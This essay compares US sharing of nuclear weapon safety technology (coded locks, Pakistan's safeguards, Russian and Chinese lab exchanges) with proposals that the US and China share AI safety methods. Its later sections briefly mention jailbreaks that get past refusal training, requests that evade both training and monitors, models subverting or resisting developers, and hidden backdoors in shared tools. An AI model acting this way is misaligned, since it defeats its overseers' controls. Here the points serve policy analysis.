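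The argument against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons starts with how it stores them. Samar Mubarakmand, a senior scientist in the program, said that Pakistan keeps each weapon in three or four parts at three or four locations. Stored this way, there is no assembled weapon to lock. If locks made the government confident enough to keep its weapons assembled, Pakistan could end up less safe. American officials worried about this kind of offsetting behavior in the 1960s.

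However, storing a weapon's parts separately does not make its uranium core harder to steal. If the parts were kept at three sites, and thieves had an independent 1 in 100 chance of success at each, their chance of collecting all the parts would be 1 in a million, but their chance of taking the core would still be 1 in 100. A Pakistani core contains about 15 to 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which a skilled group could try to use in a bomb of its own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that the parts are most exposed when guards move them between sites, many of which lie in or near areas where the Pakistani Taliban and al-Qaeda operated.

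| State of the weapon | What a thief could take | What a lock adds |
|---|---|---|
| In parts at several sites | A core, but no working weapon | Almost nothing, because the core is useful without it |
| Assembled in a guarded bunker | A whole weapon | A barrier to using it, strong only if the lock resists tampering |
| Assembled and in the field | A whole weapon, with fewer guards around it | The same barrier, unless the commander already has the code |

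Lewis thought that the weapons were probably safe from day to day and that the greater danger would come in a crisis with India. Pakistan might then assemble them and send mobile missiles into the countryside under fairly junior officers. General Khalid Kidwai, the longtime head of the Strategic Plans Division, told a journalist that the weapons would be "ready to go in no time". Pakistan might also hand out the codes in advance, in case communications failed.

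American help could make such a crisis worse even if it didn't include locks. If Pakistani leaders believed that this cooperation had revealed the weapons' locations, they might disperse the weapons early to protect them from an American raid or an Indian strike. In 2004 David Albright, a former UN inspector, warned on NBC that the assistance could raise the risk of an accidental nuclear exchange, according to the Vanderbilt Television News Archive. The American raid that killed bin Laden in May 2011 led Pakistanis to debate openly whether a foreign force could destroy their weapons. The year before, Lewis had advised Washington to respect Pakistan's limits and plan an end to the aid, because at some point the harm from suspicion would outweigh the benefit of extra fences.

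Later events favor Agnew on the narrower question of locks. In April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a 60-kilometer range meant for nuclear use against an Indian invasion. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told the Senate in 2016 that such battlefield weapons "cannot be made as secure" once deployed. A former Pakistani official said Pakistan had not deployed them by that July. The United States had withheld its locks, but Pakistan still planned to send weapons into the field, where locks are most useful. This evidence is not conclusive, because by then Pakistan said it had its own locks.

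### The controls Pakistan built

Pakistan created a National Command Authority in 2000, with civilian and military members and the Strategic Plans Division as its secretariat. The authority must reach a consensus before a nuclear strike, and the prime minister, as its chairman, casts the final vote. Current and former officials say that at least two people, and perhaps three, must authenticate the launch codes. By 2016 the division's security and intelligence branches employed more than 25,000 people, according to one of its officials. A 2010 law lets the division investigate serving and retired staff, who face up to 25 years in prison for leaking secrets.

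Accounts differ on whether Pakistan's weapons have permissive action links (PALs). Former Pakistani officers told American researchers that Pakistan had developed PALs without American help, whereas McDermott (2009), in *PALs for Pals*, maintained that its weapons still lacked them. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a PAL. Kidwai called the Pakistani system the "functional equivalent" of one, and Lewis inferred that a pilot or missile crew enters a code shortly before use. Lewis doubted that these were true PALs, because modern American ones are part of the weapon's design and resist any attempt to bypass them. The locks Kennedy ordered in 1962 would not have met that standard either. Pakistan may therefore have reached roughly the level of protection that the United States first gave its weapons in Europe, which would stop a hasty user but perhaps not a thief with time and skill.

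### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service reported that several American officials expressed confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security between October 2015 and March 2016, but those assurances are now a decade old. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the Senate in May 2009 that American knowledge of the arsenal was limited. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* estimates how many warheads Pakistan has, which reveals little about how well it guards them. The paper places less confidence in its estimates for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear states because accurate data are scarce.

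The scarcity of public information is deliberate. Feroz Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), describes how the Strategic Plans Division tightly controls what outsiders hear about nuclear matters. *Pakistan's Robust Nuclear Safety and Security Regime*, published by the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the system "a global role model" and cites a May 2024 arrangement under which the IAEA works with Pakistan's nuclear security training center. The arrangement is a sign that the IAEA values the training, but it gives outsiders no information about the warheads, which the agency does not inspect.

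## What decided whether technology was shared

Every nuclear state in the preceding cases received some American help, but the United States was much more selective about sharing anything that goes inside a warhead. The comparison below lists several recipients more than once because a country could receive one technology but not another.

### The cases compared

| Recipient | Technology | How deeply built in | Earlier technical contact | What the recipient got | How it ended |
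|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | Coded locks | Inside the weapon | Almost none | The general idea | No known reply |
| France, from 1971 | Missile reliability, weapon safety, later warhead physics | From missile parts to the warhead | Little | Missile advice, principles of locks, an offer of negative guidance | Continued after 1975 |
| Soviet Union, 1988 | Measuring test yields | Beside the device | Talks from 1987 | Instruments and measurements | New treaty rules in 1990 |
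| Soviet successor states, from 1992 | Armored blankets, railcars, dismantling equipment | Outside the warhead | The 1988 tests | Equipment and services | Russian Defense Ministry left in 2013 |
| Russia, from 1994 | Guarding plutonium and uranium | Around the material | Joint physics from 1992 | Equipment, training, methods | Mostly stopped at the end of 2014 |
| Russia, 1994–2005 | Warhead safety and monitoring | From the storage site to the dismantling bench | Joint physics and seminars | Methods and jointly tested devices, but no designs | Agreement lapsed |
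| Owners of Soviet-designed reactors, 1990s | Cooling, fire protection, operator training | Throughout the plant | Little before 1986 | Equipment, procedures, training | Some reactors closed, others ran on |
| China, from 1982 | Coded locks | Inside the weapon | Visits from 1978 | Nothing | American refusal |
| China, 1994–99 | Guarding nuclear material | Around the material | Visits by weapon scientists | Workshops and a demonstration | Broken off; civilian work resumed by 2005 |
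| Pakistan, from 2001 | Detectors, guard training, staff vetting | Outside the weapon | Little | Equipment and training | No public end date |
| Pakistan, 1998 and after 2001 | Locks and environmental sensing devices | Inside the weapon | Little | Nothing | American refusal |

How deeply a technology is built into a weapon is a better predictor of whether it was shared than who asked for it. In six of the eleven cases in the table, the equipment stayed outside any weapon, and the recipient got it every time, even when the recipient was China or Pakistan. Results varied in the other five. Moscow heard an idea in 1962, France and Russia got partial help, and China and Pakistan got nothing.

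### Weighing benefits against costs

Most earlier explanations, as Ding summarizes them, concern the provider's motives. A government compares the safety it would gain with the risk of encouraging proliferation and the political price of helping an adversary. Suppose a rival's weapons carry a yearly chance *p* of accidental or unauthorized detonation, a device removes a fraction *e* of that chance, and a detonation would do harm *H* to the provider. Helping is worthwhile if

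*e* × *p* × *H* > *R* + *K*,

where *R* is the yearly cost of leaked secrets and encouraged proliferation, and *K* is the political cost. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *e* is 80 percent, the benefit is *H* / 1,250 a year. That could still be a very large benefit, but it is spread thinly over time, whereas the political cost comes at once.

The harm from leakage, *R*, is close to zero for a fence and high for tamper protection. Even this simple calculation therefore predicts that almost everyone will get fences but few will get tamper protection.

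Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, developed reasoning of this kind into a series of formal models. They began with a dilemma. Denying critical materials to a state that is determined to build a bomb makes it more likely that the state's arsenal will be unsafe. The United States can respond in three ways:

- condemn the program, hoping that the state will give up its weapons
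- strike before the state becomes a nuclear power
- assist, conceding that nonproliferation has failed and helping to make the weapons safer

The best option depends on three factors. The first is whether American preferences on proliferation are "purist" or "pragmatist". The second is the new nuclear state's type, meaning its size, affinity with the United States and tolerance of risk. The third is whether the state has no weapon yet, has weapons but has not deployed them, is deploying them, or has fully deployed them. It makes little sense to withhold safety help from a large state that has already deployed its weapons, since a strike would be suicidal and it is too late to prevent proliferation there.

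In the signaling game for a small enemy such as North Korea, each side tries to work out the other's type from its moves. North Korea does best if the United States never attacks, whatever type the United States is, and the United States does best if North Korea never deploys, whatever type North Korea is. An early offer of locks could backfire, because North Korea might take it as a sign that no attack was coming and deploy.

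The Soviet case fits this reasoning well. Pakistan fits partly, since Washington punished it after the 1998 tests and began helping once terrorism had made American officials more pragmatic. China fits badly. It had been a nuclear power for 18 years when it asked for locks, and it was a less dangerous enemy than the Soviet Union had been in 1962, yet it got less help. The model could still explain this if Washington was more purist about China, but a model with this many factors can fit almost any history. If size, affinity and risk tolerance each take only two values, there are 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 combinations, while Ding counts six recipients or would-be recipients of American safety technology.

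A more basic difficulty is that the model has only one option for assistance. After 2001 the same American government gave Pakistan detectors but refused it locks. Pakistan's size, friendliness and stage of deployment were the same for both decisions, so something about the devices must have mattered.

### Ding's theory of tacit knowledge

Ding's explanation starts with the device. An engineer can build a simple coded switch from a description, but not the protection in a modern warhead, because he has to fit it to the particular weapon. A Russian engineer could learn from a drawing where the Americans put a weaklink, the part meant to fail early in a fire, but not whether the same fire would reach the right parts of his own warhead in the right order, or how many tests he should run to be confident that it would. Designers acquire that judgment, which is tacit knowledge, by running tests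 and seeing things fail.

Sharing safety technology is risky for both sides, because the adviser has to learn something about the recipient's design, and the recipient can learn from the adviser's questions what American designers worry about. Ding argues that sustained technical cooperation builds the trust scientists need to share tacit knowledge without giving away secrets. The Russian program illustrates this best, since nearly three years of visits, joint physics work and seminars came before the December 1994 agreement to exchange information on warhead safety and security.

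His design crosses two variables, the complexity of the technology and the strength of technical cooperation.

| | Weak technical cooperation | Strong technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Soviet Union, 1961–63: shared | No case (the theory predicts sharing) |
| Complex technology | China, 1990–99, and Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

Comparing Russia with China and Pakistan can show the effect of cooperation when the technology is complex. Comparing the Soviet Union of the early 1960s with the same two countries can show the effect of complexity when cooperation is weak. Ding used archival records and 20 interviews to check whether the people involved had acted for the reasons his theory gives, which matters because four outcomes alone could fit many theories.

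### Weak points in the theory

Moscow was the recipient in both of Ding's successful cases, while Beijing and Islamabad were the recipients in the two failures. Any other difference between Moscow and those two governments, such as the size of its arsenal or its long history of arms control talks with Washington, fits the four outcomes as well as Ding's explanation does. Even a trait assigned to each case by coin toss would separate the successes from the failures one time in eight.

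Parity is a plausible rival explanation. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have had more to learn. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests, about 16 times as many as China. A remark that was nothing new to a Russian designer might have saved a Chinese designer years of work, so the same conversation was riskier with the Chinese. Urgency is another plausible explanation. Hecker went to China in 1994 half expecting the kind of turmoil he had seen in Russia's nuclear complex, but did not find it.

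The theory's classification of locks is also a problem, because complexity can explain why Washington would not share its best locks but not why it shared nothing. Ding treats locks as simple in the 1960s and complex by the 1990s, which is fair, because American locks had changed a great deal in between. But the old kind was no harder to explain than before, and Hecker's account mentions no offer of even that.

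The most serious objection is that governments decide how much technical contact to allow. If governments that distrust a rival forbid both contact and transfer, the two will be correlated even if contact has no effect on transfer.

In the Chinese program, politics prevented cooperation on weapon safety, a subject that interested both sides. In May 1994 Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged most of the visits, advised Hecker to come as a scientist, because the academy could then deal with him directly, and warned against mixing science with official business. That October the academy's staff were particularly interested in working on weapon safety, and Hecker recommended it to the Energy Department as one of four opening subjects. The State Department left it out of the program it approved, and Hecker says that Los Alamos then lost the close ties with Chinese weapon designers built during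 the earlier visits. Los Alamos still hoped that joint work on subjects such as nuclear waste would create enough trust to take up weapon safety later. Its scientists evidently believed in something like Ding's mechanism but were unable to try it.

This case also shows that acquaintance is not enough. Seventeen years passed between Agnew's visit to the Chinese test site and the break in 1999, while only six passed between the joint tests of 1988 and the warhead exchange with Russia. If contact matters, it must be through the amount of joint work, which was largely up to Washington.

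Ding answers the argument from politics by saying that motives matter but are not enough, because how assistance happens also matters. The best support for this comes from inside the Russian program, where politics was the same for everyone. The three working groups of the warhead exchange operated under one agreement, yet the storage and transport group moved much faster than the dismantlement group. The sensitivity of the subjects can explain that difference, but not a general willingness to cooperate. However, a sensitive subject might slow a group down even if its members trusted each other completely.

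Law is a weaker rival than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty puts Russia and China in the same class, and neither was an American ally, so the law cannot explain why one got a warhead exchange and the other got workshops on export controls. It was a real obstacle for Pakistan. Even there, Ding's account of the talks has the Americans asking for details of Pakistan's weapons, which would have been an odd thing to do if they had already concluded that the law ruled out any help. (They may have wanted the details for intelligence.)

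The recipient's weapon posture does not explain the decisions either. Pakistan stored its weapons in parts, and locks might have encouraged it to assemble them. But American officials had the same worry about Soviet missiles in the early 1960s and described the locks to Moscow anyway.

### Cases outside Ding's four

France fits Ding's explanation only in part. American advisers helped the French with complex technology, and the help deepened the longer the two sides worked together, as Ding would expect. But with this ally, the political decision seems to have come before the technical trust. The contact began because Nixon wanted better relations with France, and it slowed when the two governments quarreled in 1973. Some officials thought the safety work needed no special justification. Ding quotes John Morse, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, who wrote in 1971 that the United States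 should work on weapon safety with interested allies at all times, and "even with our potential enemies on occasions". Morse could not understand why Washington had not pressed the matter earlier.

The 1988 experiment reverses the order that the theory suggests. The two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together, yet each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. They agreed on rules and used a recorder designed not to record the sensitive part of the signal, so neither had to rely on the other's discretion. This is consistent with Ding, since the experiment helped create the contact that the later Russian work depended on. But it also means that good engineering can replace trust at the start, at least for a narrow task that both governments want done.

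Tacit knowledge and secrecy usually go together in weapons work, but the reactor programs help to separate their effects. Running a reactor safely takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, yet operators with little history of contact passed it on through plant exchanges and simulator training. Money, liability and the dispute over closing reactors delayed the work far more than distrust between engineers did. In the French program, by contrast, sharing met resistance even when it required no tacit knowledge. In 1975, two White House aides advised against telling the French whether their re-entry vehicle material had passed a radiation test, although a one-word answer would have been enough.

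So secrecy was the greater barrier, and tacit knowledge made it harder to overcome. People can openly teach tacit know-how that isn't secret, and governments can decide exactly what to release when secret know-how is easy to state. Ding's theory is most useful when know-how is both tacit and secret, because nobody can specify in advance what a long conversation between designers will reveal. That describes the warhead exchange and the advanced locks well, but not most of the help the United States gave, which was fences, detectors and railcars.

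When cooperation broke down in 2014, American and Russian specialists had worked together for more than twenty years, longer and more closely than in any other case between rivals. Their governments still ended nearly all of it within a year. This is another limit on Ding's theory but does not refute it, because the theory concerns how transfers become possible. The Russian case is still discouraging evidence for anyone who hopes that technical trust will protect a program from a political crisis.

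### Whether trust between scientists survives a political break

Personal ties can last a long time without official support. Yang and Ray Nix, later a Los Alamos theorist, were postdoctoral fellows in the same physics group in Copenhagen in 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test. Their governments had no diplomatic relations, but the two stayed in touch, and when Yang came to Los Alamos fourteen years later he already had a friend there. The contacts he then made led to Agnew's visit to the test site.

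Some ties also survived the Cox committee's 1999 charges. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had co-written a history of the Chinese bomb, kept his access to China's nuclear organizations. In January 2004, Hecker passed through Beijing on a trip to North Korea with Lewis and was able to meet Hu Side, the academy's former director. By August, Los Alamos had listed possible joint subjects, with the benefits, risks and precautions for each. But Hu expected government officials to play a key role in any new work, and the Chinese side told the Americans' partners not to use the term "lab-to-lab". The list produced no joint work with the weapon designers because neither government would compromise on the wording of a letter.

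The surviving friendships led to talks, but not to the transfer of any safety device for weapons. The Stanford workshops of 2014–2020 built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists, according to Brandt and Hecker, and the meeting that NTI helped to host in July 2026 kept experts talking. These contacts keep people informed about each other's problems and would save time if the governments changed their minds about sharing technology.

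The Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons programs separated completely after the two governments fell out in the late 1950s. Hecker's review of Russian sources found that the Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together again in 1992. After more than thirty years, few of the people involved can have had old friendships to revive. Both governments wanted the work, and the scientists got to know each other as they did it.

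## Proposals to share AI safety methods with rivals

Jason Matheny, who became head of the research institute RAND in 2022, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He took the name from the coded lock that Kennedy's officials described to Moscow in 1962–63. Other researchers have since used the same comparison to argue that the United States could help a rival, usually China, keep its AI systems under control without helping it build more powerful ones.

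### From weapon locks to AI

Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on the technology. In 2021 the commission recommended that the United States seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The recommendation did not involve sharing technology. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on such a commitment in November 2024.

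Later proposals called for sharing more technical material. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cited the locks as a precedent for working with a competitor that builds some of the world's most advanced AI systems. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues also cite them in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), as a case in which the leading country shared technology because it was in its own interest. They write that the United States gave the Soviet Union "basic designs", but American officials disclosed only the general idea.

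Most people who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI focus on topics other than the sharing of safety technology between rivals. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Many of them discuss an international agency modeled on the IAEA, or controls on advanced chips modeled on controls on uranium and plutonium. On sharing safety technology, she relies on Ding's article. Other researchers have suggested studying INTELSAT, through which countries built a shared satellite network, and the American–Chinese laboratory exchanges of 1994–99, which are a discouraging precedent.

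Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even though AI and nuclear weapons are very different, because it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defense of studying the history, but it is no reason to expect that sharing would work. Her selection also favors the comparison. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so a writer who concluded that nuclear history has nothing to teach would probably not have been among the 43.

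### What the claim says

The claim is that some methods make a rival's AI systems safer without making them more capable, so the leading country gains by giving them away. For a particular method, three things have to be true:

- It makes the rival's systems less likely to cause harm that would reach the leading country.
- It adds little to what those systems can do.
- Explaining it does not reveal other secrets.

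Some safety methods also improve a model's performance, an effect researchers call a "capability externality". The effect is large for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The training makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also much more useful.

IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a list of subjects for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, proposes sharing safety methods that do little to advance AI capabilities. Its examples are techniques for keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other, discouraging them from seeking excessive influence, and detecting potentially hazardous behavior.

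The test for sharing a weapon lock also applies to AI safety methods. The harm a method prevents has to outweigh the political damage from sharing it and the harm from leakage, *R*. For AI, *R* has to include the value of any capability the rival gains. Supporters of sharing claim that *R* is close to zero for some methods.

When a safety method also raises capability, its effect on the leading country's lead depends on whether the two countries invent it together or the leader gives it away. Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 and its rival's scores 90. If they jointly invent a method that adds 5 points to both scores, both systems become more powerful but the gap stays at 10. If the leader already uses the method and shares it, the rival rises to 95 and the gap falls to 5. A government that cares mainly about its lead would object only to the gift, while someone who fears powerful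 AI in anyone's hands would object to both.

Even a method that adds no capability could backfire if it encouraged the rival to use its systems sooner. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can make a technology race more dangerous because competitors deploy less mature systems faster. American officials feared that locks on Soviet weapons would lead to the same offsetting behavior.

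### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and 21 colleagues published the most detailed attempt to sort safe subjects from risky ones in April 2025. They considered four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work advances what the most capable systems anywhere can do.
- It helps the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It exposes other national secrets, such as weaknesses in computer networks.
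- It gives the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then considered these risks in four areas where governments or researchers had begun or proposed to cooperate. They reasoned from examples and did not run experiments or calculate scores.

| Area | What the rivals would work on | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about an AI system or a data center | Easier | Checking a known fact rarely improves a system |
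| Protocols | Written procedures and standards | Easier | They mostly record what everyone already knows |
| Infrastructure | Computing clusters and research software | Harder | A rival could use them to build stronger systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a system can do and how safe it is | Harder | Some tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Verification tools could check how much computing power a developer had used to train a model without revealing how to train a better one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The American recorder for the 1988 nuclear tests worked on the same principle.

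Verification still has risks. An inspector in a data center may learn what chips it contains and how its owners protect it. A country that helps develop a verification tool might hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. But few of these tools are ready to share. Methods for checking how a country uses its chips are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models.

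Protocols carry little technical risk, but they can become political. The World Trade Organization requires its members to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors can use this rule to justify imposing standards on foreign companies when those same actors largely pushed the standards through an international body. The researchers regard such abuse as the exception.

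The most promising protocols are for protecting a model's weights, much as countries guard plutonium. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Rivals could agree on standards for protecting weights, and on ways to confirm that a developer meets those standards, without revealing their own defenses. Countries have long done something similar with encryption standards.

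Sharing safety evaluations could help a rival build more capable AI systems. Testers looking for dangerous abilities need to know the most a model can do, so they search for ways to bring out its best performance. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their models. A rival that learned such a method from a safety test could apply it to its own systems. A rival trying to develop a dangerous ability could also use a good test of that ability to measure its progress.

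Not every evaluation raises these problems. A test of whether a model makes false or biased statements reveals little that matters to national security. Governments can also share the software that runs tests while keeping the most sensitive tests to themselves. Several countries' AI safety institutes used two such programs, Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot*, in a joint trial.

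Sharing infrastructure is risky because it has many uses. Researchers could use a shared computing cluster for large safety experiments, but they could also use it to develop a dangerous system. Bucknall and colleagues expect that a rival would find it hard to gain a large advantage from the cluster without the other users noticing.

Bucknall and colleagues also discuss systems that monitor and control an AI model while it is running. These are probably the closest thing in the paper to a weapon lock, because they limit what a model can do after its developers have built it. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together on testing such systems without the risks of testing the models directly.

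The paper supports only part of the claim. It examines the downside of sharing, *R*, and leaves the benefits to later research, so it cannot show that sharing the easier subjects would prevent many accidents. It also does not separately assess alignment techniques, the methods for making an AI system pursue its developers' intended aims. The subjects it favors are mostly checks and procedures around an AI system, much as the equipment the United States shared most readily was outside the warhead.

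### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese scientists have cooperated far more than their governments have. They work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A Chinese developer can therefore learn a published safety method without help from the US government. Government approval matters mainly for methods that companies or agencies keep to themselves.

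American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held a separate meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024. The promise about nuclear weapons followed that November. In July 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", calling it modest but vital. Countries that work in parallel can pursue the same goal without opening their laboratories to each other. Before the two governments met in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to go further by agreeing on which safety concerns were urgent and sharing AI research.

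At the White House that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Like the nuclear risk reduction centers of 1987, the channel would carry warnings but not necessarily safety methods. The two sides would also need to agree on how much to reveal and on what counts as an incident, since a warning is of little use if each country defines an incident differently. Bucknall and colleagues had proposed incident standards as one of their easier subjects.

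US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to promising a transfer of methods on 10 November. He told an audience in New York that the United States and China expected to exchange practices for keeping AI under human judgment and "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

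How much this would reveal depends on what Bessent meant by "practices". Bucknall and colleagues consider it fairly safe to share protocols, such as when developers test a model, who reviews the results and what would delay a release. Sharing evaluation methods, such as how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, is riskier because it can make a rival's models more capable. A joint test would be riskier still, because each side might need special access to the other's model.

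Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep it under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

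AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An AI system that picked a single target for a drone might break the first rule but not the second. Both versions are rules about who decides. Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, the countries can adopt either version without revealing how any system works, but neither version gives them a technical means of controlling AI.

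### The limits each side has set

Bessent warned in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. After Shenzhen, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead may help the United States defend against such attacks, but it would not reduce the risk of an accident in a Chinese system, as sharing safety methods is meant to do.

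Trump is wary of both rules and helping a competitor. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An exchange of testing practices could fit this position, since neither country would have to accept a binding rule.

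Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has said that the countries can cooperate without sharing core technology. Withholding core technology would rule out little of what Bucknall and colleagues favor, but it could exclude safety methods that developers build into a model's training.

The United States has meanwhile tightened its limits on the hardware that makes AI systems more capable. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Washington can withhold chips and offer advice on testing without contradiction, because the case for sharing safety methods depends on separating safety from capability. China may still be less willing to discuss its testing methods with a government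 that is trying to slow its progress.

Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.

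## How AI alignment techniques differ from nuclear safety devices

The main reason to doubt Matheny's comparison of alignment techniques to permissive action links (PALs) is that an alignment technique usually changes the AI system itself, while a PAL is a separate lock that doesn't affect the force of the warhead's explosion. Alignment techniques also differ from PALs in how well they work, who owns them and how much of them is already public, and some of these differences make them easier to share.

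### Safety training also makes a model more useful

Training a model on human feedback improves its answers as well as its safety. Other safety research has also improved AI capabilities, though in less obvious ways. RAND cites interpretability research, in which scientists study a model's inner workings, largely to provide evidence that it is safe enough for its purpose. In a few cases, their discoveries inspired model designs that were more efficient but no safer. Such designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

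Human feedback can also instill whatever values the trainer prefers, including Communist Party ideology. Similarly, a lock on a Soviet weapon would have kept it under the Kremlin's control, which Kennedy's officials preferred to leaving it with a rogue colonel.

Some safety methods are easier than others to separate from capability. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) contrast a language model's ability to explain nuclear physics, which is a capability, with its refusal to give details of bomb-building, which is a safety measure. They argue that governments can cooperate on safety research while limiting access to capability research. Nuclear cooperation did not always keep the two separate either, since American help to France covered both weapon safety and missile improvements.

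Supporters of sharing also argue that China's researchers will find most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Suppose that the rival would find a method by itself in *m* months. Sharing it now brings *m* months of extra safety, worth *b* a month to the leading country, and costs *m* months of lost advantage, worth *c* a month. With a political cost of *K*, sharing is worthwhile if

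*m* × (*b* − *c*) > *K*.

If *c* is larger than *b*, sharing is a mistake no matter how soon the rival would have found the method. If *b* is larger, *m* still has to be long enough for the total net benefit to exceed *K*. For example, if *b* − *c* is 2 units a month and *K* is 12 units, sharing is worthwhile only if the rival would have needed more than six months. Sharing a method the rival would soon have found anyway therefore does less harm but also less good. The best methods to share are those that companies have little commercial reason to look for, because a rival would probably take longest to find them.

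### Alignment methods are less reliable than locks

Weapon specialists had great confidence in modern American locks. In April 2025, by contrast, Bucknall and colleagues called the alignment of AI models fragile. Users could still "jailbreak" models by finding inputs that got around their training to refuse certain requests. The researchers also warned that current safety methods offered limited guarantees and might not carry over to AI systems that act more independently.

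Testing alone is a slow way to establish high reliability. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without failing, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model meets the one-in-a-million limit that the US Department of Defense sets for a warhead in an accident would take about three million tests. Weapon engineers need fewer tests because they combine two independent switches. AI developers can combine safeguards too, but theirs may not fail independently. A single clever request might get past both a model's training and the program that monitors it. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random.

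An unreliable method is riskier to share because the recipient may trust it too much. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which could let Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". It worries that China might put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into military systems, where a malfunction could start a crisis. By the earlier formula for locks, if an alignment method removes 30 percent of the risk from each use of a system, total risk still rises if use grows by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4.

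However, the first weapon locks were also unfinished when American officials described them. An adviser can share failures as well as methods. A warning that a training method fails under certain conditions should make a recipient more cautious, although, like the negative guidance Kissinger offered France, it could also save some wasted effort.

### The danger can come from the system itself

A lock on a nuclear weapon keeps people from using it without authority. The weapon's designers don't have to consider whether it will resist them, because it takes no actions of its own. AI developers do have to consider whether a model will resist them, and Bucknall and colleagues include "intentional subversion by models" among the threats that tests of monitoring systems should cover.

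In this respect an AI model is more like the Chernobyl reactor than like a warhead. The reactor's main flaw was in its core. Guards and fences could not fix it, and foreign specialists could not help while the designers kept it secret. Similarly, an American trying to explain why a Chinese model was misbehaving would need to know what it had done and probably how its developer had trained it. Companies and governments might be reluctant to reveal either.

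Some safeguards avoid this problem because they work from outside the model. A developer can run a second program that blocks dangerous actions, limit which computers the model can reach, or require a person to approve certain steps. A rival can use the same controls on a model of a different design, and they also help against people who misuse the model. However, a very capable model may find gaps in these controls that the developer missed.

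### Companies own the models

Kennedy could order locks for American weapons by signing a memorandum, and his officials could decide what to tell Moscow. Most developers of advanced AI models are private companies, so Shoker and colleagues conclude that many measures to build confidence between states will have to involve them. A company may refuse to share a method it paid to develop, particularly with a competitor.

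Companies also move knowledge across borders for their own reasons. Microsoft set up a research institution in Asia in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a way of building models with many layers. Bucknall and colleagues say this greatly advanced the whole field. A government that carefully controls what its own officials share may therefore control only a small part of the knowledge that crosses its borders.

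Private ownership does not prevent cooperation on safety. After Chernobyl, reactor operators cooperated through their own association. In China, a research institute under the industry ministry has published voluntary AI safety commitments, and several leading developers have signed them. Companies also have a selfish reason to cooperate, because a serious accident with one developer's model could bring strict regulation for all of them.

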